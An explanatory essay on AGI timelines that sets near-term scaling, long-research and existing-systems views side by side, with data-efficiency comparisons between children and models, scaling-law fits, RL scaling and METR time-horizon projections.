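# How far away is human-level AI? Near-term scaling, a twenty-year scientific problem, or systems we already have

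## The question and the three positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Researchers, company heads and forecasters disagree widely about how far away it is, even though they are judging much the same systems. In autumn 2026, some said it had already arrived and others expected it by 2028. A few months earlier, the median forecast from one standing panel of experts was 2050.

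Some of this disagreement arises because people define AGI differently. The rest is about what today's systems still lack. On the near-term scaling view, more computing power and more training of the present kind will supply whatever is missing within a few years. On the long-research view, machines learn far less efficiently than people, and human-level AI will have to wait one to three decades for a scientific advance in how machines learn or in what they run on. On the existing-systems view, today's systems are already general enough, and the remaining work is engineering and adoption.

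### How present systems learn

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, and often images and sound, and produces text in reply. It processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word.

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model works through a very large body of text, predicting each next token. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. Predicting well requires grammar and considerable knowledge about the world, and the model acquires much of both over trillions of tokens.

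Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, many times. A program or a person scores the results, and the training procedure makes attempts like the better ones more likely. RL needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, but it doesn't need text that contains the answer. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. "Scaling" means using more compute, usually with more data and more parameters, while keeping the method broadly the same.

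Developers normally don't change a model's parameters after training. A user can still teach the model something by putting it in the current input. For example, given a description of an unfamiliar file format and three samples, the model can often handle a fourth. This is called in-context learning, and it disappears with the input because the parameters stay the same. With continual learning, a system would keep learning from experience after its release and retain both the new knowledge and what it knew before, as an employee does over the first months in a job. Developers partly make up for the lack of continual learning with an agent harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, a store of notes and repeated attempts. One point in dispute is whether notes can replace real learning.

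Data efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Models are less data-efficient than people, needing perhaps thousands of times as much data. Data efficiency is linked to generalisation, which means performing well on cases unlike those seen in training. A learner that generalises well needs fewer examples because it can apply what it learns from each one to more cases.

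### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about human-level AI in two ways. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some participants in the 2023 round answered the first question and others the second. AI Impacts published the newest round, from December 2024, in September 2026. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation of labor an even chance by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap was larger in the previous round,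 at about 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the surveyors do not know why the gap is so wide, but think that the definitions and phrasing account for part of it. One guess is that "occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges, whose jobs involve physical presence and public trust, while "task" suggests something done at a desk. If so, much of the 56-year difference comes from the wording, and neither date on its own is a safe guide to what researchers expect.

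Forecasters outside that survey also choose their own definitions of human-level AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Under the panel's definition, a system must outdo professionals in the top tenth of their field across nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), compares this forecast with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee complains that nobody will know in a year whether Benaich was right.

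The earliest estimates put human-level AI in the past. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. R&D World reports that he defined it as an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, even if the app goes viral and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. A sceptic with a stricter definition could accept all of this and still think AGI is decades away.

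At the other extreme, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 must derive general relativity by itself. Almost no human could pass. Yet Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, some twenty years before the panel's median, though his test looks harder. Definitions therefore explain only part of the spread in dates, and Hassabis and the panel's median expert also disagree about the technology.

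Another source of confusion is that "general" and "human-level" measure different things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely express themselves. Someone who cares about breadth can date AGI to those early models, as Agüera y Arcas does. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. No amount of skill acquired by reading the whole internet would meet Bach's definition, so the definition already contains most of the long-research position.

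### What each position claims

| Position | What is missing | Data and learning | Rough date | What to fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term scaling | More compute, data and training of the present kind | Inefficient learning is tolerable: scale makes up for it, or AI that does AI research removes it | 2027 to about 2030 | Chips, data centres, larger training runs |
| Long-research | A scientific advance in learning, or in hardware | Inefficient learning is the main obstacle, and more data will not make up for it | About 2035 to 2055 | Many long-running research projects, new kinds of hardware |
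| Existing-systems | Nothing fundamental | Models generalise well enough; in-context learning and good harnesses do the rest | Now, or already past | Products, integration, adoption |

The near-term and long-research positions disagree over whether it matters that machines learn inefficiently. A machine that needs thousands of times as much practice as a person can still become equally good if someone can supply it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and former chief scientist at Meta, thinks this will fail: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which quotes him, concedes that scaling still works so well that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop.

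*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the long-research position concrete by naming six gaps: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The list is useful, but the post's claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six now looks too strong. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) cites a score of 62.7 percent on this test, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved with a standard harness in September 2026. That is at least some progress on generalisation, though it does not settle how far the skill extends.

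Even if human-level AI needs a new method, that doesn't settle when it will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next such event equals the time since the last. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old, which suggests another nine years for an advance of the same size. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which suggests another sixteen. The post also gives a 25 percent chance of an advance within three years in the first case and within five in the second. These figures fit a formula in which the chance of an advance within *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one, so that *a* = 9 and *t* = 3 give 3/12. People use Lindy's Law when they know almost nothing else, and the formula doesn't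 account for how hard the missing idea is. But it does show that someone who rejects scaling entirely still needs an argument for why human-level AI would take decades.

### The two readings of "physics problem"

The long-research position sometimes goes under the slogan that human-level AI is a physics problem, which can mean two quite different things.

Calling human-level AI a scientific problem can mean that learning lacks a theory of the kind physics supplies. A physicist can calculate the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine before anyone builds it. Nobody can yet calculate in this way how much a learner could gain from a given body of data, or explain why people need so little. Dan Roberts, a physicist who moved to OpenAI, thinks such an understanding is possible. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he compares a neural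 network to a large collection of atoms, whose overall behavior physicists can understand without tracking each atom. He also expects new ideas to matter more as scaling runs into its economic limits, but that doesn't commit him to a particular date.

The slogan can also refer to the hardware. Calculation takes energy and gives off heat, and moving data around a machine takes time. The Decoder reported that Tim Dettmers of the research institute Allen AI had sketched three paths for the field and estimated that conventional data-centre scaling could continue for about two more years. At the time of the report, xAI's cluster of 200,000 graphics processors was still a plan.

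The difference matters for planning. If a theory is missing, the right idea could come from a small group at any time and might run on chips that already exist. If hardware sets the limit, progress depends on new devices and power supplies, and a better theory helps only to the extent that it reduces the computation needed. The two readings are connected, because an inefficient learner needs more computation and so reaches the physical limits sooner. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes this argument when it calls closing the learning gap through scale alone physically impossible, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation of the electricity that further scaling of RL would require.

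### Mixed views and other ways of sorting

Many people hold parts of two of the three positions. Hassabis is the clearest case, because his date for AGI fits the near-term position while his list of unsolved problems fits the long-research one. In January 2026 he called the systems of the day "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos, but by October he was giving a date of 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he counts continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers still have to solve.

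Other researchers share Hassabis's combination of views. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Of those polled, 22 percent said that AGI exists, another 44 percent expected it within five years, and 52 percent said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The sample is far too small to represent the field.

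The combination is often coherent because its proponents expect AI to do the missing research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, after which data inefficiency and similar limitations would "melt away relatively quickly". Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 percent chance over three years of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research with compute and real-world data roughly fixed. His median for full automation is 2040, which would fit the long-research position, but he based it on doubt about the feedback loop rather than on an unsolved problem of learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experts also disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress.

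Others sort the debate differently. Mint divides it into two camps, those who think AGI is a couple of years away and those who think AI has a long way to go, with no separate category for people who think it is already here. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, sorts people by how capable they expect AI to become. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), the first "pill" is accepting what AI can already do, the second is accepting that it will do a great deal more, and the third is accepting that within a natural lifetime it will do approximately everything better than people. This gives four positions, from taking no pills to taking all three, and Mowshowitz thinks only taking two or three is reasonable.

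People who agree on Mowshowitz's scale can disagree about the path. A researcher who expects a new learning method to produce superhuman machines in 25 years has taken all three pills, as Kokotajlo has, but the two would spend a research budget in opposite ways. People who think existing systems are already AGI may have taken one, two or all three pills, because that belief doesn't settle how much further AI will advance. Mowshowitz's scale is useful for judging how much change the world should prepare for. The division by path is more relevant to deciding what to build next and which results would show that a forecast was wrong.

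## How much data people and models need to learn

Children hear or read roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on little text, uses the same figure as its upper limit. Its organisers, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, call this a "human-sized" amount in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Leading models are trained on far more, though their developers seldom publish how much. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), however, released its Olmo 3 family of models with the full training data, as Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) reports.

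### One child and one model

According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in a final stage. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the total is about 4.6 trillion words. If a child takes in 100 million words while growing up, that is about 46,000 childhoods of language, which would take a child more than half a million years.

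The figure of 45,000 varies between models. It is 84,000 for SmolLM3, a smaller open model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before its final stage. The "Chinchilla" rule for getting the best model out of a fixed training budget calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 140 billion tokens, or about 1,050 childhoods. Olmo 3 had about forty times that. Developers exceed this amount because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains. A model trained on only 140 billion tokens would be weaker, but it would still write fluent English.

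The two learners also end up knowing different things, so the ratio doesn't compare how much data each needs to learn the same thing. Olmo 3 learned programming, chemistry and more facts than any one person knows, while a twelve-year-old can follow a conversation in a noisy kitchen and tell when someone is joking.

### Three objections to the sum

Yann LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. In some versions of the estimate he puts the flow of data along the optic nerves at 2 megabytes a second, and in others at 20, which gives a total of 115 or about 1,150 terabytes. Olmo 3's pre-training text comes to 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token. By this count the child has received between 5 and 49 times as much data as the model, even though the model has received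 more words.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. At the lower rate, an hour spent looking at a ceiling delivers 7.2 gigabytes, more than thirteen times the text of an entire childhood (about 0.53 gigabytes by the same four-byte rule). Successive moments of vision, unlike successive sentences, are nearly identical. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. The estimate does show that a child has far more to learn from than words, but not how much of the difference in language and reasoning between people and models comes from that.

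BabyLM has produced some evidence on whether pictures help models learn, and so far it is discouraging. For several years participants could train on image-caption pairs as well as text, but according to Choshen and colleagues, no entry that did so beat the organisers' baseline models. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) suspect this was partly because the image data came in a pre-processed form that was awkward to use. They also gave an award to a workshop paper whose image-and-text models did beat the baselines. Captioned photographs also provide much less than a child gets from four years of looking around and handling objects.

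Another objection is that a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so pre-training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. The size of the genome lets us test part of this argument. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or under 1 gigabyte. Adding a full gigabyte to the child's 0.53 gigabytes of language lowers the ratio from about 45,000 to 15,000. The egg also carries some information outside the DNA sequence, but even counting ten times as much inherited information leaves the ratio above 2,000. These figures are generous, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

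The genome also couldn't hold much of what an adult knows. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* cites the common estimate that the brain has 100 trillion connections. A one-gigabyte genome has 8 billion bits, or one bit for every 12,500 connections. DNA can therefore specify rules for growing and adjusting the network, and perhaps some strong starting tendencies, but it is too small to list the connections.

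This answers only half of the argument from evolution. The genome's size limits how much evolution could pass on to a newborn through DNA, but not how much trial and error went into finding that genome. Olmo 3's 7 billion parameters, for example, take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, but were trained on 23.7 terabytes of text. Nobody has a usable count of the experience behind the genome. A short description is enough to specify a learner as efficient as a child, which is encouraging for researchers who want to build one, but evolution took a very long time to find it.

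The last objection is that a user of a finished model doesn't care what it read beforehand. If a clerk and a model can both learn a new filing system from one page of instructions and three examples, the ratio for that task is about 1. By this count, in-context learning is as data-efficient as human learning, at least on tasks where it works.

It is unclear how often models learn new ideas from examples in their input. Second Thoughts suggests that the examples may only help models recall ideas from training. The essay's evidence, from August 2025, was that models struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding a rule from a couple of examples. That evidence is out of date, since ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.5 percent on the original puzzles in July 2026. But developers can train models on similar puzzles, so the score weakens the doubt without removing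 it.

Models also need training data to develop in-context learning, the ability to learn from text in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM models by prompting alone, with no examples and no further training for each task, and concluded that the models train on too little data for robust in-context learning to emerge. They point to earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 19 to 38 childhoods of language.

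| What counts as data | Person | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Model's data divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.53 GB (100 million words) | 23.7 TB | About 45,000 |
| Language and genome | 1.5 GB | 23.7 TB | About 15,000 |
| Language and ten times the genome | 10.5 GB | 23.7 TB | About 2,300 |
| Sight to age four, at 2 MB a second | 115 TB | 23.7 TB | About 0.2 |
| Sight to age four, at 20 MB a second | 1,150 TB | 23.7 TB | About 0.02 |
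| A new task that one page can teach | One page | One page | About 1 |

### What a model learns from a childhood of text

BabyLM holds the training data at a human level and measures what the model can do. Participants may use up to 100 million words in the main track and up to 10 million in a smaller one. About 29 percent of the organisers' own collection is speech to and around children, and most of the rest is film subtitles, children's stories, dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025, a model may see at most ten times the word limit in total, counting repeats. Before that, entries that repeated the text many more times had an advantage, and the organisers considered hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

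The first round of the BabyLM Challenge attracted 31 papers and 162 models (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). For cognitive science, Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a child.

Models trained on little text have learned grammar more easily than other language skills. The BLiMP test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Charpentier and colleagues report that in 2025 some entries trained on 100 million words or less scored about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, every entry scored below both Llama and people. A workshop paper on implied meaning, such as what a speaker suggests by giving an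 oddly short answer, found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

Progress between rounds has been slow. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. The organisers retrained it as a baseline for 2025, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track, against 58.4 for the winning new entry. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry came out ahead, 58.3 to 57.3. The top score was about five points higher with ten times the text. Many participants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better. Extra compute brought no clear benefit in either text-only track.

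The 2026 results look much the same. The best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75 percent on 6 May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top overall score in the 10-million-word track was 42.25 on 8 September, and that the eight best entries from other teams were within 1.13 points of one another. The best overall score in that track in 2025 was 42.3, but the organisers have since changed both the tests and the averaging. The ten models in the comparison scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP and 36 to 41 percent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5 percent.

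With the methods tried so far, models trained on ten million words learn a fair amount of grammar but almost no physical common sense. One could read this as support for LeCun, because a child learns what happens to a dropped cup by dropping cups. It also fits the simpler explanation that such facts are rare in so small a text.

Yang and colleagues credit the research behind their top entry to their AI system, Qiushi Engine, which they say reviewed the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments autonomously. Its first model scored 42.02 and its second 42.25. This is a small example of AI working on data efficiency, and Kokotajlo expects such work to make the problem go away.

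### Spending compute in place of data

BabyLM's organisers limit repetition but not compute, partly because, by some estimates, a child's brain does more calculation than any entry. This suggests that models could learn from little text by using much more compute on it. Developers have a practical reason to try this. Each year, web text grows by about 3 percent while pre-training compute grows fourfold, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

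Their experiment fixes the data at 200 million tokens of web text, about one and a half childhoods' worth, and tests how good a model can get with no limit on compute. They measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The obvious methods are to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Earlier work had found that about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but with many more passes, or too large a model, the loss starts to rise because the model memorises its training text at the expense of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The lowest loss these methods reached was 3.75, equivalent to guessing among about 43 equally likely tokens.

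Two old techniques did much better. The first, weight decay, pulls every parameter towards zero during training, which makes memorising costly. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving along a smooth curve:

loss = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, and 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach if the curve held. The other technique, ensembling, trains several models from different random starting points and averages their predictions. The models tend to learn different features of the text, so the averaged prediction is better than any single model's. The estimated loss with both techniques is 3.17 as the size and number of models go to infinity, which is equivalent to a choice among 24 tokens.

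The researchers estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss as the combined recipe. That figure is an extrapolated limit. For the best system they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the figure was 3.75 times. The final system doesn't have to be huge to keep most of the gain, since a single 300-million-parameter model that learned from text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

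It is uncertain whether the saving would hold for trillions of tokens. The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the loss to curves of the form *A* / *D*^α + *E*, where *D* is the amount of data. If two methods share the same α and *E*, the better one saves a constant factor of data at every scale, equal to (*A*₁ / *A*₂)^(1/α), where *A*₁ is for the ordinary method and *A*₂ is for the better one. The fitted values of α were about 0.23 to 0.24, so cutting the avoidable part of the loss by a third has the same effect as using about five times as much data. Small errors in the fit therefore cause large errors in the estimated saving, and Olmo 3's training text is 3,700 times larger than the largest set in the experiment.

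Several groups have built on this since. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) kept the 200 million tokens and used a helper model to write up to 32 rephrasings of each document. Mixing these into the training text had the same effect as using 1.48 times as much data. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting short explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. The helper was Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on vastly more text, so some of the improvement may come from that earlier training. The team argues that learning from a stronger model doesn't explain all of the improvement, but it hasn't yet trained a helper on the same small dataset.

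Other work tries to reduce the compute this approach requires. *q0* (2026) proposes making hundreds of passes over a fixed text and collecting many different models along a single training run, instead of training each from scratch. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers a formula for dividing compute between fresh text and text derived from it. Changing the network can also reduce the data needed. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some of the transformer's layers with recurrent ones, matched Olmo 3 on a broad test of knowledge after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. That is Ai2's own figure, but it comes from a model of realistic size.

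If all of these savings multiplied in full, which nobody has shown, they would cut the data needed by a factor of about 19 (5.17 × 1.80 × 2), and the ratio of 45,000 would fall to about 2,400. These quick gains from fairly simple changes show that ordinary training wastes a good deal of its data, but they still leave models far less efficient than a child. Kim and colleagues' largest models had seven parameters for each token of text, whereas the brain has something like 750,000 connections for each token of a child's language. If bigger, well-regularised learners really do get more from scarce data, making models much larger relative to their data could improve efficiency a lot further, though the brain also uses its connections for sight and movement.

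### From scratch, a new skill, and on the job

All of these ratios concern learning from scratch, but people often support them with examples of someone who already knows a great deal learning a new skill, such as driving. Second Thoughts notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions of hours and were still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. That is a ratio of at least 10,000. But the teenager has also spent sixteen years, or about 93,000 waking hours, watching objects move, and a million hours of driving is only about eleven times that.

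Trained models can learn new material from less data than their pre-training would suggest. Kim and colleagues (2025) also taught mathematics to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The usual procedure, with 73 billion tokens of mathematical text, raised its average on three tests from 24.3 to 39.2 percent. An ensemble of eight models reached 40.6 percent with only 4 billion tokens, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of that saving came from correcting poor settings, and running eight models takes eight times as much computation. The ensemble also still needed about as much text as 30 people read in childhood to get moderate marks in school mathematics.

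Reinforcement learning has its own difficulty with new skills. As Second Thoughts points out, an attempt graded only as a pass or a fail yields about one bit of information. That is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute, but when a project takes a month, each copy of the model gets only about one bit a month. Developers must then either run many copies or find a way for the model to learn from what happened during the attempt. A person who fails at such a project usually knows several things to do differently next time.

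Lasting learning on the job is a separate problem, because a model could learn a new skill from very little data and still lose it when the conversation ends, or keep it and lose another ability. Yang and colleagues found that extra training on one kind of relation could improve their small models' performance on it while damaging their ordinary language ability. To limit the damage, they added a training term that held the model's predictions steady on ordinary text. Two runs with this method both did modestly better than plain continued training. In some of their other tests, a model regained its score on familiar items but still failed when the names were new, so a recovered score is weak evidence that a skill has survived.

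The practical consequence, according to Second Thoughts, is that "everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." Notes and long inputs can carry a lot from one hour to the next, but long inputs are expensive and, according to the essay, probably won't be enough for large projects. Finishing one part of a job also changes how a person sees the rest, and little of that gets into the notes.

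### How each position reads the gap

On the near-term scaling view, a developer has to supply the extra data only once, because every copy of a model starts with everything learned in training, while a person's education serves one person. Spread over a million copies, 45,000 childhoods' worth of data comes to less than a twentieth of a childhood each, so by this measure a model needs less data than a person. The argument is strong for knowledge that everyone needs, such as English or calculus, provided that the text exists to teach it. Where text is scarce, defenders of this view can point to the experiments that replace data with compute.

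What a system learns at work is harder to share. Some proponents expect developers to apprentice copies to every occupation and merge the results into one model. Second Thoughts questions this, because training in accounting and training in therapy would change the same network in different directions, and nobody has shown how to combine the changes. The accounting copy would also have learned its clients' secrets, which the developer would have to keep out of the merged model. Much of what makes an employee valuable is specific to the workplace, such as knowing who approves the invoices and which supplier is always late. That knowledge is no use at another company, so copies would have to learn it separately at each workplace.

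Supporters of the long-research position argue that a model that needs thousands of lifetimes of text is missing some principle the brain uses, and that it will learn poorly wherever data is scarce. Their best evidence is the genome, which holds the recipe for an efficient learner in under a gigabyte. The fixed-data experiments support their view less than they might seem to. Weight decay and averaging, both decades old, improved data efficiency by a factor of five, which suggests that ordinary engineering will close some of the gap, though nobody knows how much. If such improvements run out while a factor of a thousand remains, the case for a missing principle will be much stronger.

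People who think existing systems are enough consider the amount of training data irrelevant, just as an employer hiring a translator doesn't ask how many books she needed to learn French. They care how much explanation a model needs to do a given job compared with a person, and that ratio can be close to 1. This argument works well for jobs that can be explained in a brief, but less well for jobs that need ongoing explanation, because the system needs the same briefing each time.

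## The case that scaling will reach human level within a few years

The case for near-term scaling rests on two trends. Models have improved at a fairly predictable rate as developers put more resources into training them. The length of the tasks that models can finish is also doubling quickly, and month-long projects look only a few doublings away.

### The scaling law and the supply of text

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, is the origin of the Chinchilla rule, and it fits the results to one formula:

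L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the loss on unseen text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A* / *N*^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small, and *B* / *D*^β is the part that comes from having too little data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two parts shrink as the model and the data grow, while *A* and *B* set their overall scale. *E* is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have, because several words could reasonably come next in almost any sentence.

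Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), they report that the published values fit those points poorly and give corrected ones. The difference matters most for data. Halving the data term means multiplying *D* by 2^(1/β), which is about 12 with DeepMind's values and less than 7 with Epoch's.

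| | DeepMind, 2022 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Growth in data that halves the data term | 11.9 times | 6.7 times |

Epoch's correction to DeepMind's fit is less encouraging than it looks. Adding text shrinks the data term, the part of the loss due to limited training data, by a larger proportion under Epoch's fit, but that term is also smaller to begin with. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fits predict almost the same loss, 1.94 under DeepMind's and 1.97 under Epoch's. The data term accounts for 0.16 of the loss in DeepMind's fit and only 0.08 in Epoch's.

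Text is also running short. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The whole stock is a little over eight times that, which is enough to halve the data term once on Epoch's fit but not quite enough on DeepMind's. Repeating and rewording text could stretch the supply, as the fixed-data experiments did on a small scale, but public text alone will not support much more growth in pre-training.

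Even if it fit the data perfectly, the formula would describe only how well models predict text. Forecasters can't tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can run a payroll, so they also need some measure of the work that models can do.

### What developers have added since 2022

Both fits describe pre-training as it was in 2022, and much of the progress since then has come from outside pre-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's charts showed the model's scores rising with both the amount of RL and the amount of thinking it did on each question. Developers then put such models into agent harnesses, and none of these methods needs much new human text.

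In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argues that this new kind of scaling takes a great deal of compute. From the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimates that raising the score on a hard school mathematics competition from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times as much thinking, or about 10,000 times as much RL. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking improves a model about as much as 100 times the pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Because RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, Ord concludes that developers would have to increase RL a millionfold to get that step.

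Labs could scale up RL quickly at first because they started from so little. If RL takes 1 percent of a model's training compute, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9 percent. Once RL takes half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. On this argument, the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain from bringing RL compute up to the level of pre-training.

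Ord's figures come from one model and one exam, and they assume that the RL method stays the same. A better method would change the slope. But his argument implies that progress should slow once RL makes up a large part of the training budget, a prediction others can check.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has produced the trend that forecasters use most. It timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took them from a second to 16 hours, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's decline. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length means the time a human needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may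 spend only ten minutes on a two-hour task.

In 2025 METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) adds that the doubling time may have dropped to four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR replaced some flawed tasks, added longer ones and found a faster trend, with a doubling time of 89 days when measured only from 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if every four months and 17-fold if every 89 days.

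Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year), or 13.9 times as long. Reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months at the faster of the two rates below and 27 months at the slower.

| Task length | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
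|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

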